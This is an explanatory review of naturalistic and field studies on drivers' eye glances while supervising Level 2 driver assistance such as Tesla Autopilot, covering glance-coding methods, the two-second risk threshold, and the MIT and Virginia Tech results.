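# Where drivers look while supervising Autopilot and similar driver assistance: evidence from real roads

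## What must a driver watch when the car steers itself, and how are glances measured?

Level 2 driver assistance, or partial automation, steers a car and controls its speed at the same time while a human driver supervises. It usually combines two older functions. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are examples. The driver must keep watching the road, and since about 2016 researchers have been putting cameras into such cars to find out whether drivers do.

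In *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the driver remains responsible for "object and event detection and response", which means noticing a stopped lorry or a cyclist, for example, and responding. Anderson, Glaser and Klauer (2024), in *Evaluation of Eyes Off Road During L2 Activation on Uncontrolled Access Roadways*, quote the full definition, which adds that the driver "supervises the driving automation system". Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018), in *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, cite an earlier edition, which also says that the system must disengage as soon as the driver asks and that the driver decides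 when it is appropriate to use it.

A level describes what the driver is supposed to do, even if the driver doesn't do it. In SAE's example, a driver who fails to monitor the road while using ACC still has the role of driver. Similarly, a car does not become Level 3 because its driver falls asleep. The level also depends on which functions are on, so the same car can operate at Levels 0, 1 and 2 on one trip. Lane keeping assistance, which only nudges the car back when it drifts, falls outside the scheme because it does not steer continuously.

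Newer software still requires the driver to supervise. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as still a Level 2 system, with the person behind the wheel responsible at all times. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, November 2026) compares a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver with the company's fine print, which requires that driver to watch the road too.

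### Why researchers measure the eyes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued for looking at drivers' eyes in its 2017 report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot had driven at 74 mph into a semitrailer that was turning across its path. The car's sensors and software did not identify the truck, and Tesla had not designed them to do so. Level 2 systems of that generation could not reliably recognise crossing traffic. The investigators calculated from sight lines that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other, and a supervising driver is there to use that time when the system misses a hazard.

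At the time, Tesla and several other carmakers judged whether a driver was supervising by measuring the torque of a hand on the steering wheel. The NTSB called this a poor substitute for measuring attention, since driving is "an inherently visual task" and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. It also cited many psychological studies in which people did badly at passive vigilance, which means watching a machine that nearly always works. There was therefore reason to expect drivers to become inattentive, and to check for this by observing their faces.

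Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021), a review of some 175 behavioural studies, explains that drivers can look at something without noticing it, as when they check a junction and then pull out in front of a motorcycle. They can also notice things without looking directly at them. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, and the periphery makes up more than 95% of the visual field. Experienced drivers can hold a lane using peripheral vision alone, but they respond slowly that way when the car in front brakes. Level 2 systems take over lane keeping, but drivers must still watch for braking ahead, which requires looking at the road.

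### Own cars, lent cars and a teddy bear

In a naturalistic study, people drive where and when they choose, with cameras running and no experimenter in the car. The most naturalistic studies use the drivers' own vehicles. Anderson and colleagues used data recorded in 50 privately owned cars around Washington, DC, and analysed 771 stretches of driving by the 12 participants who had suitably equipped Teslas. These participants had bought the system and used it in everyday driving, but they were few and not representative of the driving public.

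A field trial is a naturalistic study with borrowed cars. Russell and colleagues, working for the federal road safety agency NHTSA, lent ten cars of five makes to 120 people for four weeks each and recorded 216,585 miles of driving. A researcher first demonstrated the assistance functions, much as a dealer might, and nobody received a make they already owned. Lending cars allowed a larger and more balanced group, split evenly by sex and between two age bands, but the drivers were new to the cars they were given.

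In both designs, the driver chooses when to switch the system on. In the field trial, the odds of having more of the assistance active were about twice as high on limited-access interstates as on business or industrial streets, and about half as high in rain as in clear weather. A raw comparison of "on" with "off" is therefore partly a comparison of road types and weather. Researchers try to correct for this by matching the samples. Russell and colleagues took their "off" samples only from moments when the driver could have used the system, above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings. Anderson and colleagues compared samples from the same driver, matched on factors such as time of day. But matching does not account for why the driver switched the system on. Someone who switches on Autopilot because a message has just arrived will look away more with the system on because of the message,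 not the system.

An experiment on real roads avoids that problem because drivers don't choose when to use the system. In *Bears in our midst*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) had people drive a Mercedes-Benz C300 for an hour with its Level 2 system on or off, as assigned. A vehicle with an oversized pink teddy bear on the back overtook them three times. Cameras filmed the drivers' glances, and the researchers later asked what they remembered of the bear. A naturalistic study cannot arrange for every driver to meet the same surprise. However, the experiment's drivers spent only an hour in an unfamiliar car, under artificial conditions. Russell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people took somewhat less than an hour to stop behaving differently for the cameras, which would be a large part of such a drive.

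### From video to glances

Studies can record hundreds of thousands of miles of video, so analysts hand-code drivers' glances only in short samples, called epochs, usually 10 to 30 seconds long. Russell and colleagues used 15-second epochs, running from ten seconds before a randomly chosen moment to five seconds after it. Their 1,295 epochs with steering and speed control both active total less than five and a half hours of footage, from 70,384 miles driven that way.

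Trained coders then go through each epoch frame by frame and assign the driver's gaze to one area from a fixed list: forward, left or right windscreen, a mirror, the instrument panel, the centre console, a phone, a passenger, over the shoulder, or eyes closed. A glance is the period during which the eyes stay on one area. Russell and colleagues used 15 frames per second, so each frame lasts about 0.07 seconds and the method can time a half-second glance reasonably well. It records the area of gaze but not the angle, so a coder can see that the driver is looking at a phone, which is visible in the video, but cannot tell which of two cars ahead the driver is watching. The work is slow, and coders in the field trial worked shifts of at most six hours to stay alert.

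Automatic tracking uses a camera, often with infrared light, and software that estimates which way the head points and, where it can find the pupils, which way the eyes point. It does this many times a second for whole trips. The equipment is far less unwieldy than the 1970 headgear that Kotseruba and Tsotsos picture. The software gives only a direction, so the researcher must use the cabin's layout to work out which area the driver was looking at. A glance towards the lap could be at a phone or food. Head tracking alone is less precise, since a driver can look down at the speedometer without moving the head. Sunglasses and glare can make either method fail, leaving gaps in the record.

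### Five measures, and what counts as "the road"

Suppose a driver makes *n* off-road glances in an epoch, lasting *d*₁, *d*₂, … *d*ₙ seconds. Researchers summarise them in five ways:

- the number of glances, *n*
- eyes-off-road time, the sum of all the durations, in seconds or as a share of the epoch
- mean glance duration, which is that sum divided by *n*
- the longest single glance
- the share of long glances, meaning the proportion of the *n* that last more than two seconds

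Total eyes-off-road time and the length of individual glances can vary independently. A driver who checks a map with six quick looks may spend as much time looking away from the road as one who reads a text message in a single stare, but few people would call them equally safe.

All five depend on which glances count as off the road. Anderson and colleagues ran every analysis twice, once counting only the forward view as on-road and once also counting mirrors and instruments. Russell and colleagues had used a definition between these two.

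| Where the driver looks | Forward only (Anderson and colleagues) | Mirrors and instruments included (Anderson and colleagues) | Mirrors included, instruments not (Russell and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | on-road | on-road | on-road |
| Mirrors, side windows, edges of the windscreen | off-road | on-road | on-road |
| Instrument cluster | off-road | on-road | off-road |
| Centre screen, phone, passenger, objects in the cabin | off-road | off-road | off-road |
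| Over the shoulder | off-road | off-road | off-road |

None of these schemes is obviously right. Counting only the forward view treats a careful mirror check the same as a look at a phone. The field trial's classification has a different problem, which Russell and colleagues partly acknowledge. Many cars use the display behind the wheel to show whether the system is on and whether it can detect the lane markings, so looking there can be part of supervising. A Tesla Model 3 has no instrument cluster, so its driver reads the speed off the centre screen, which all three schemes treat as off the road.

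An invented example shows how much the results depend on which areas count as on-road. In a 30-second epoch, a driver looks at the instruments for 0.6 seconds, the left mirror for 0.8, the centre screen for 2.4, a phone for 1.2 and the rear mirror for 0.5, and otherwise looks ahead. If only the forward view counts as on-road, there are 5 off-road glances totalling 5.5 seconds, with a mean of 1.1 seconds, and 20% of them are long. If the mirrors also count, there are 3 off-road glances totalling 4.2 seconds, with a mean of 1.4 seconds, and 33% are long. If the mirrors and instruments both count, there are 2 totalling 3.6 seconds, with a mean of 1.8 seconds, and 50% are long.

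The driver's behavior is the same under both schemes. The glances that the more generous scheme excludes are short, so the driver looks better on total time but much worse on mean duration and the share of long glances. Only the longest glance, at 2.4 seconds, is unchanged. Comparing the share of long glances between studies is therefore risky unless they used the same boundary.

Within one study, the difference in eyes-off-road time between driving with the system on and off is less sensitive to what counts as on-road, as figures from Anderson and colleagues suggest. When only the forward view counted, their Tesla owners averaged 6.88 seconds of eyes-off-road time per 30-second epoch with the system on and 4.58 with it off. When mirrors and instruments also counted, the averages were 3.94 and 2.05 seconds. The gap is about two seconds under both definitions, but the relative increase is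 about 50% under the first and nearly 100% under the second.

Epoch length also affects the results, especially the longest glance, because a longer recording gives more chances to catch a long one. For one comparison, Anderson and colleagues trimmed their epochs to the last ten seconds and added some ten-second epochs from limited-access roads. With the system on, and counting only the forward view as on-road, the average longest off-road glance was 1.17 seconds, compared with 1.79 seconds in the full 30-second epochs.

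### Where the two-second line comes from

The two-second threshold for a "long" glance comes from studies of crashes in manual driving, and whether it means the same with a Level 2 system on is a separate question. Its usual source is *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, 2006), which used data from the 100-Car Study, an early naturalistic project that recorded ordinary driving over 18 months. For each crash or near-crash, the researchers added up the time the driver's eyes were off the forward road from five seconds before it began to one second after. They did the same for 5,000 six-second samples of uneventful driving, a quarter of the 20,000 they had drawn, because they lacked the resources to code the driver's eyes in the rest.

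The comparison is an odds ratio, (*A* × *D*) / (*B* × *C*), where a value of 1 means no association with risk. *A* is the number of crashes and near-crashes in which the driver's eyes were off the road for a given total time, and *B* is the number in which they were never off it. *C* and *D* are the same two counts for uneventful driving. The ratio was 1.31 for totals up to half a second, and 0.82, 0.92 and 1.26 for the next three half-second bands. None of these differed reliably from 1. For totals above two seconds it was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.78), or 2.27 when glances at mirrors and traffic checks through the side windows were left out.

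This is decent evidence that looking away for longer is associated with more crashes and near-crashes, but weaker evidence that the risk jumps at two seconds. Klauer and colleagues set the bands in advance, and the last one covers everything from just over two seconds to the full six. The interval for the band below it runs from 0.89 to 1.79, so a gradual rise would fit the data as well as a sudden jump.

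The two seconds were also a total, so three 0.8-second looks at a phone within six seconds would exceed the threshold. Later writers often apply it to single glances instead. Anderson and colleagues, for example, note that their drivers' longest glances averaged 1.79 seconds, below the two seconds of Klauer and colleagues. But the two figures measure different things, and with an average of 1.79 seconds, many epochs could still include a glance well over two seconds. The length of single glances did matter in the older data. The longest glance before a crash averaged only about 1.5 seconds, but that was over half a second longer than the average for near-crashes.

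The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined rear-end crashes and near-crashes in a larger collection of manual driving, from the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2). The research team first repeated the older analysis, with what the volume describes as the same six-second window, and then looked at the timing of glances. Most of the crashes in the sample involved glances shorter than two seconds. Typically the driver looked away just before the gap to the car in front began to close, and looked back too late. A long glance is more dangerous than a short one, but long glances are rare, and short ones are so common that some coincide with sudden braking ahead. The best single predictor the team found was the share of time the driver's eyes were off the path between three seconds and one second before the crash, but it did not account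 for the risk by itself.

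## What did MIT find when it filmed Tesla owners using Autopilot?

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has been filming drivers of partly automated cars for about ten years in its Advanced Vehicle Technology study. Carmakers, suppliers and insurers pay for the study through a consortium formed in 2015. Toyota was a founding member, according to MIT (2025).

*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes the study's design. Its 2019 update lists 29 cars: 23 Tesla Model S and Model X, and two each of the Volvo S90, Range Rover Evoque and Cadillac CT6. By then, 122 drivers had covered 511,638 miles in these cars over 15,610 days of recording. The study has since grown to more than 750,000 miles, according to *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023). *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving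 Assistance* (2024) uses data from an MIT group of 37 people around Boston who each had a car for four weeks and together drove for over 2,200 hours.

Consortium members may use the data for their own purposes. According to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025), co-director Bryan Reimer told the consortium's tenth-anniversary meeting that it had published only some of its results. This selective publication is a reason for some caution, although the Autopilot findings are not particularly favorable to driver assistance.

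### Owners, borrowers and a box in the boot

People joined the study either with their own car or with one of MIT's. Owners let the team keep its equipment in their cars for more than a year. The team found them through flyers, social networks, internet forums and word of mouth, and paid them for time spent on installation, maintenance and questionnaires. Borrowers kept a car for about four weeks and commuted in it. They had to travel on particular highways and pass checks of their criminal and driving records. They had an hour and a half of training, then drove for at least half an hour on a multi-lane highway with a researcher beside them.

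The Autopilot findings come from owners who bought an expensive Tesla and volunteered to have cameras in it. They are probably keener on the technology than most drivers.

A small computer in the boot recorded video at 30 frames per second from webcams pointed at the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead. Some cars had a fourth webcam aimed at the instrument cluster. The computer also logged position, acceleration and the messages on the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's components. Carmakers publish little about what those messages mean, so the team saved all of them in raw form, including those nobody could yet decode. The team also disabled transmission so that the recorder could never send a command to the steering or brakes.

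Software then aligned the camera video with the CAN messages frame by frame. This is essential for gaze research because if the clocks were a second apart, a glance made just before Autopilot came on would be counted as one made with it on. The team threw out trips by anyone who had not consented, trips that participants asked it to delete, and recordings shorter than 30 seconds.

Fridman and colleagues had hoped to replace hand-coded epochs, which leave nearly all the video unexamined, with neural networks that would classify glances over whole trips. MIT had 2.2 billion frames of drivers' faces, about 20,000 hours. But the best-known Autopilot results come from epochs, in three papers by Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon, Bruce Mehler and Bryan Reimer. The last of these used 290 epochs, which would total less than five hours even if each had lasted a full minute. The news site ScienceAlert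 wrote that this paper used data from almost 500,000 miles of travel, but that is roughly the mileage of the entire study.

### Before and after the driver switches off

The first paper, *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), is about times when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves. According to Yang and colleagues, the study compared where drivers looked and how much control of the steering wheel they kept, before and after they took over.

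The driver, the trip, the weather and usually the road are the same just before and after a disengagement. Comparing those moments therefore avoids much of the bias in a raw comparison of driving with the system on and off, where roads and weather differ. Disengagements are also plentiful, because drivers switch the system off far more often than it switches itself off.

The team later modelled 290 moments when drivers switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and more at areas unrelated to driving, ScienceAlert reports.

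### A step or a slope?

Drivers might look away more with Autopilot on because supervising a system that nearly always works is tedious, and their attention fades over time. They might also change their behaviour as soon as the system is on, because they have already decided to let it do more of the work or are in the habit of doing so. Data from disengagements alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Autopilot has usually been running for a while by then.

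In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), the same team therefore followed 16 Tesla owners through whole periods of Autopilot use on free-flowing highways. They coded drivers' glances and hand positions around the time drivers engaged Autopilot, around the time they chose to disengage it, and during "steady-state" epochs in between. If attention declined gradually, drivers should have been less attentive in the steady-state epochs than just after engagement.

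MIT found that glances downwards and to the centre screen rose above 18% immediately after drivers engaged Autopilot, and that the proportion of hands-free driving went up by 32%. This pattern lasted until drivers were close to disengaging the system.

This counts against boredom as the main explanation for the shift, at least within a single drive on a clear highway. It also suggests that a car that started monitoring its driver only after, say, 20 minutes of automation would miss most of the behaviour. The result does not cover learning over weeks or months, because the drivers already owned the cars and may have settled into their habits long before filming began.

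An immediate jump would also appear if some drivers switched Autopilot on in order to look at something else, such as a message that had just arrived. Timing cannot distinguish the two explanations, since both predict a jump in the first seconds. The distinction makes little difference to describing what drivers do while supposedly supervising. It matters more for predicting what they would do without Autopilot, because some of the drivers who switched it on to read a message would have read it anyway, and others would have waited until they parked.

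ScienceAlert quotes the researchers as suggesting that drivers may misunderstand what Autopilot can do, and that its good performance reinforces the mistake. A sudden change in glances when drivers turn on Autopilot would fit the idea that they already hold this mistaken belief. It would equally fit drivers who understand the limits and take the risk anyway, and glance data don't measure belief.

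### How to simulate a sequence of glances

The third paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021), uses 290 epochs around non-critical, driver-initiated disengagements to build a statistical model that can generate artificial glances. By combining these glances with simulated braking, engineers can estimate how often a driver would be looking at the screen when the car ahead brakes, without waiting for thousands of filmed braking events.

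Total eyes-off-road time isn't enough for that, since many quick looks and a few long ones can add up to the same total. A simulation has to reproduce how long each glance lasts and where the eyes go next, so the researchers modelled both durations and transitions between areas. With those two parts in hand, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Start with the eyes on the road ahead and Autopilot on.
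2. Draw a duration at random from the fitted distribution for road glances under Autopilot. Say it comes out at 3.1 seconds.
3. Draw the next area from the transition probabilities. From the road, the odds might be 50% for down or the centre screen, 20% for the instrument cluster and 30% for mirrors and side windows.
4. Draw a duration for the chosen area, perhaps 1.4 seconds at the screen.
5. Draw the next area again, now with the probabilities that apply to someone looking at the screen. Usually the eyes return to the road, but sometimes they move to the lap first.
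6. Carry on until the glances fill the epoch, then repeat the whole thing thousands of times, and do the same with the manual-driving values.

(The numbers are invented.) The durations have to come from a lopsided distribution, since most glances are short and a few are very long, and the long ones matter most for missing a hazard. The transitions preserve the order of events. If a driver looks from the screen to their lap without looking at the road in between, two short glances make one long period with eyes off the road, which a table of average durations would not show.

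The simplest version of this recipe has a weakness. If where the driver looks next depends only on where they are looking now, the simulation has no record of a half-read message once their eyes return to the road. A real driver in the middle of a message is more likely to look down again. The model could therefore get the lengths of single glances right but spread them too evenly over time.

### What the Bayesian mixed model adds

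The researchers fitted both parts with Bayesian generalised linear mixed models. Each term in that name describes a feature that deals with a problem in the data.

*Generalised linear* means that the model adds up the effects of several factors but does not force the outcome into a bell curve. For durations, a typical form is

log(expected duration) = *a* + *b* + *u*

where *a* depends on the area, *b* is the change for that area when Autopilot is on, and *u* belongs to the individual driver. The logarithm keeps predicted durations above zero. For transitions the outcome is a choice among areas, so the model predicts probabilities that add up to 1.

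A *mixed* model combines effects common to everyone, such as *b*, with the personal term *u*. It includes *u* because glances from one person resemble each other. If one owner supplied 60 of the 290 epochs and happened to stare at the screen, a model without *u* would count that owner's habit as 60 separate pieces of evidence about Autopilot.

The personal terms also stop the model from reading too much into a driver with few recorded glances. In a simple case, the estimate for one driver is a weighted average,

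*w* × (driver's own mean) + (1 − *w*) × (group mean), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*)

where τ is the spread between drivers, σ the spread among one driver's glances and *n* the number of that driver's glances. Take a group mean of 1.2 seconds, τ = 0.2, σ = 0.8, and a driver whose own mean is 2.0 seconds. With only 4 glances, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 1.36 seconds. With 64 glances, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.84. The spread τ is useful in its own right, because a simulation can draw new values of *u* from it and so create drivers who were never in the study.

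A *Bayesian* fit gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, with their probabilities, instead of a single best value. A simulation can draw a new set of plausible values for each run, so its results reflect both chance variation in glances and uncertainty about the true parameters. That uncertainty is considerable when the data come from so few people.

The model reproduced the glance pattern that the researchers had observed across drivers. This was a necessary check, but because it used the same drivers who supplied the data, it doesn't establish that the model would predict glances by other owners, on other roads or with a later version of Autopilot. Yang and colleagues used eight Tesla drivers from the same MIT study, all of them men, whose trips dated from 2016 to 2018. This gives some idea of the age and make-up of the MIT sample.

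### Longer looks, and looks at different things

The researchers modelled glance duration and transitions separately, so they could distinguish two changes that a total would combine. With Autopilot on, off-road glances lasted longer, and where drivers looked also changed. Driving-related off-road glances were less frequent than in manual driving, while glances down and to the centre screen were the most frequent and the longest. ScienceAlert reports that drivers were more likely to look at the side windows, side mirrors and rear-view mirror when driving manually.

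Of the glances down or to the centre screen, 22% lasted more than two seconds with Autopilot on, against 4% in manual driving. This category includes glances at anything below the windscreen line, such as a phone in the lap, although ScienceAlert describes them as glances at Tesla's central screen. A 2022 study of touchscreen use in Mercedes cars by Ebel, Berger and colleagues, *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, restates the result as a 425% increase in the share of long glances, which implies a manual figure of 4.2%. It adds that the mean glance became 0.3 seconds longer.

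If the 0.3-second increase and the 22% describe the same glances, many glances probably stayed about as short with Autopilot as in manual driving, while a minority became much longer. If every glance had instead lasted 0.3 seconds more, the share over 2 seconds could have risen from 4% to 22% only if 18% of glances in manual driving had lasted between 1.7 and 2 seconds. That is very unlikely when only 4% lasted longer than 2 seconds.

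As an invented example of how glance length and frequency combine, suppose a driver looks at the road for 4 seconds after each off-road glance. In manual driving, 70% of off-road glances go to mirrors and side windows and last 0.7 seconds on average, and 30% go to the screen or lap and average 0.9 seconds. With Autopilot on, 30% go to mirrors and side windows and average 0.8 seconds, and 70% go to the screen or lap and average 1.2 seconds.

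| Invented case | Mean off-road glance | Off-road share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0.76 s | 16.0% |
| Only the lengths change | 0.92 s | 18.7% |
| Only the destinations change | 0.84 s | 17.4% |
| Both change | 1.08 s | 21.3% |

Here the change in how long glances last adds 2.7 percentage points alone, and the change in where drivers look adds 1.4 alone. Together they add 5.3, more than the sum of the two, because the glances that become more common are also the ones that lengthen most. A safety engineer would want to know the two effects separately, because a limit on what the screen can display might change where drivers look, whereas a warning after two seconds affects how long they look.

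In their fitted model, Morando and colleagues found little difference in the length of on-road glances, so the drivers were not making up for longer looks at the screen with longer looks at the road. In the invented case, on-road glances would have to lengthen from 4 seconds to about 5.7 to bring the off-road share back to 16%.

A drop in mirror glances is harder to judge, because the count alone can't distinguish a harmless drop from a risky one. A driver who stays in one lane using Autopilot needs the mirrors less than one who is about to overtake. But a driver who never checks them has less idea where to go if the car ahead stops suddenly.

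### Is driving just after a disengagement normal driving?

Part of each difference between Autopilot and manual driving may have nothing to do with automation, because drivers seldom switch Autopilot off without a reason. They may be about to change lanes, take an exit or slow for a queue. Drivers doing any of these look in the mirrors and not at the screen, so the comparison would be between cruising and manoeuvring as well as between Autopilot and manual driving.

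Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often this happens in MIT's own data. They examined 525 occasions when the eight Tesla drivers took over from Autopilot, and grouped them by what the car did in the next ten seconds. In the largest group, 324 cases, the car continued at about 63 mph with little braking or steering. In the next largest, 119 cases, it slowed by 17 mph on average. They then used map data to check whether the car reached a ramp or a smaller road within a minute. It did in 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, on average 22 and 15 seconds after the takeover. Across all the groups, it did in about 42% of cases.

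So even when a disengagement appears uneventful, the driver is often starting to leave the highway. A short recording just after the switch-off would mostly show the driver preparing to exit, such as by checking a mirror or moving to the right-hand lane, and not taking the ramp.

*Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) reports 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers over 691 hours. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than with Autopilot, even though they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. Another MIT analysis, *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), found that even slight steering and speed changes were associated with Autopilot disengagement, though that result is based on two drivers.

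A much larger dataset from outside MIT is consistent with this. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers made by 364 drivers, in many makes of car and on all kinds of road. Turns made up 4,192 of them, stops at lights and signs 3,090, and lane changes, including merges, 2,581. The driver simply continued in lane or behind another car in only 6,329. Highways have few junctions and traffic lights, so it is fairer to leave out the turns and stops. Lane changes make up 28% of the remaining takeovers.

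Rough arithmetic with figures from different samples suggests that manoeuvres explain only part of the gap. The calculation assumes, in the objection's favour, that drivers preparing a manoeuvre never take a long glance down or at the screen, and that 22% of other manual drivers' glances there are long, as under Autopilot. Manoeuvring drivers would then have to account for about 82% of these glances after disengagement to bring the overall share of long ones down to 4%. Exits within a minute account for 42% of Yang and colleagues' cases. If 28% of the rest were lane changes, the total would reach about 58%, and the predicted share of long glances would be about 9%.

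The calculation does not account for the possibility that drivers who have just taken the wheel are unusually alert for a few seconds, whatever their reason for doing so, which would affect every epoch. Researchers also cannot simply remove the awkward cases by checking why each driver took over. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) points out that MIT's data do not record drivers' reasons, so researchers have to infer them from the car's movements.

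The timing can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. The 16 owners in Morando and colleagues' study became more attentive again as they approached disengagement, so they were more attentive in the last seconds with Autopilot on than they typically were while using it. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged. Some of the "Autopilot on" footage therefore shows drivers who were already taking over.

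| What may happen around a disengagement | Effect on the gap in total off-road share | Effect on the gap in long screen glances |
|---|---|---|
| After switching off, the driver checks mirrors for a lane change | Makes it look smaller, if mirrors count as off-road | Little direct effect |
| After switching off, the driver ignores the screen while manoeuvring | Makes it look larger | Makes it look larger |
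| Before switching off, the driver has already looked up | Makes it look smaller | Makes it look smaller |

The 22% is therefore more reliable than the comparison with 4%. It describes glances made with Autopilot on, and if drivers were already looking up by then, the usual figure is higher. Manoeuvres could have lowered the 4% for manual driving, so "five times as many long glances" is the least reliable way to state the result. The drop in mirror glances under Autopilot is also doubtful, because a lane change after disengagement would produce that contrast on its own.

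The first 2021 paper includes steady-state epochs from the middle of a spell of Autopilot use, away from any handover. Drivers looked down and at the screen about as much in these epochs as they had just after engagement, so the Autopilot side of the comparison doesn't depend on moments near a handover. The engagement epochs compare Autopilot with the manual driving before it, so an approaching exit cannot explain a jump in these glances when drivers engaged Autopilot. But that manual driving may also be unusual, because the driver may have only just merged and settled into a lane.

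The comparison most needs data on Tesla owners driving manually in free-flowing traffic, well away from any handover, and neither end provides it. Owners who like Autopilot may do little of this driving, since those are the conditions in which they turn it on. The matched samples of Anderson and colleagues come closer because they were not tied to a disengagement. They also showed drivers spending more time looking away from the road with the system on, though mostly on roads with junctions and driveways, where manual driving leaves less time to look at a screen.

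## Why did the largest early American study find almost no change?

While MIT was filming Tesla owners, a team at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute was running the federal field trial, in which 120 people borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks each. Russell and colleagues reported that these drivers did things other than driving about as often, and looked away from the road for about the same share of the time, whether the Level 2 system was on or off. The institute was also recording people who owned such cars, around the same city and in nearly the same months, and those owners did look away more with the system on. Because the coders' training was also the same, comparing the two groups is a good way to work out why the trial's result differs from MIT's.

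### What the borrowers did

The trial's analysts randomly selected 15-second segments from each driver's four weeks of driving: 1,295 with steering and speed control both on, 1,083 with one of them on, and 1,052 with neither. They wanted to learn about drivers, so they aimed for the same number of segments from each person, however much that person used the system. The results therefore describe a typical participant better than a typical mile of assisted driving.

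Coders noted whether the driver did anything besides driving. The driver did nothing else in 40.1% of the epochs with both features on, 38.0% with one on, and 34.0% with neither, so the borrowers, if anything, did other things less often when more features were on. After Russell and colleagues adjusted for the road, traffic, weather, car, and the driver's age and sex, the differences among the three levels just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0506).

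Much of the difference in secondary tasks came from talking. Drivers were on a hands-free call in 5.8% of epochs with both features on and 10.1% with neither, and were talking to a passenger beside them in 15.7% and 18.2%. They browsed on a phone in 3.8% and 4.9%, and sent or read texts in 0.4% of both. Drivers can talk without looking away from the road, so the total number of secondary tasks is a poor measure of where they looked.

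The study also defined secondary tasks broadly, counting singing, dancing and nail-biting, as well as "monitoring the instrument panel", which drivers supervising a Level 2 system should do. Russell and colleagues give two different rates for monitoring the panel, about 18% of epochs in one table and about 10% in another, but in both tables the rate is nearly the same with both features on as with neither. The 15-second window raised the totals too. Drivers had a secondary task in about 62% of all epochs, but when the researchers looked at only six seconds of each, the figure fell to 53%. That is close to the 52% in SHRP 2, the older and larger study of manual driving, which had used six-second samples.

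During secondary tasks, the borrowers had their eyes off the road 13.2% of the time with both features on, 11.2% with one and 11.7% with neither. Glances at mirrors and side windows counted as on the road, and glances at the instruments counted as off it. A test of all three levels together gave a p-value of 0.11, so chance could easily have produced differences of this size.

With both features on, drivers did tasks less often but looked away more during them, and the two differences nearly cancel. They had a task in 59.9% of epochs and looked away for 13.2% of the time in those, which comes to 7.9% of all the sampled driving. With neither feature on, the figures were 66.0% and 11.7%, which comes to 7.7%.

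When drivers had no secondary task, the coders found eight long glances at the instrument cluster with both features on and one with neither. Russell and colleagues took the glances at the instruments as a sign that drivers were checking on the system and concluded that the borrowers were actively supervising. They also found no reliable difference in the rate of crashes and near-crashes.

### Four hours in a Tesla

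The same team had 48 other people each drive a Tesla Model S alone from Blacksburg, Virginia, to a charging station in Bristol, Tennessee, and back, about 125 miles each way. Half drove by day and half at night. The researchers told them to use the assistance whenever they felt comfortable, and they had both features on for 9,143 of the 10,401 miles.

These drivers, too, were less likely to be doing something besides driving when both features were on (64.7% of epochs, against 72.7% with neither on). But when they were doing something else, their eyes were off the road 20.8% of the time, against 15.6% in manual driving. That gap of 5.2 percentage points is more than three times the gap in the main trial.

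Russell and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.25) and described the trends in the long drives as similar to those in the main trial. But the test was weak. People who use the system for nearly the whole trip do very little manual driving to compare it with, and the 15.6% is based on only 48 epochs. With so few, the data are compatible with either a substantial increase or none.

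### Owners around the same city

The owners came from the Virginia Connected Corridors study, in which the institute recorded 50 privately owned cars for about a year each. The twelve Tesla owners whom Anderson and colleagues later analysed appear to come from this group.

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed 30 of the 50 drivers. They left out some cars because the study's software could not reliably detect from the dashboard icons whether the assistance was on. The 22 men and 8 women drove 359,155 miles. Twelve had Teslas, and the others had Hondas, Acuras, Hyundais, Fords, a Chrysler and a Jeep. Several of these cars only steered back when they drifted towards a lane marking. That does not count as Level 2 under SAE's definition, but Dunn and colleagues grouped these cars with the rest.

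The researchers matched each ten-second epoch in which steering and speed assistance were both on with another from the same driver in which both were available but off. The two epochs in each pair also matched on weekday or weekend, part of the day, and speed to within 5 mph, and no trip supplied more than one epoch. This gave 200 pairs. Coders could follow the driver's eyes in 195 epochs of each kind.

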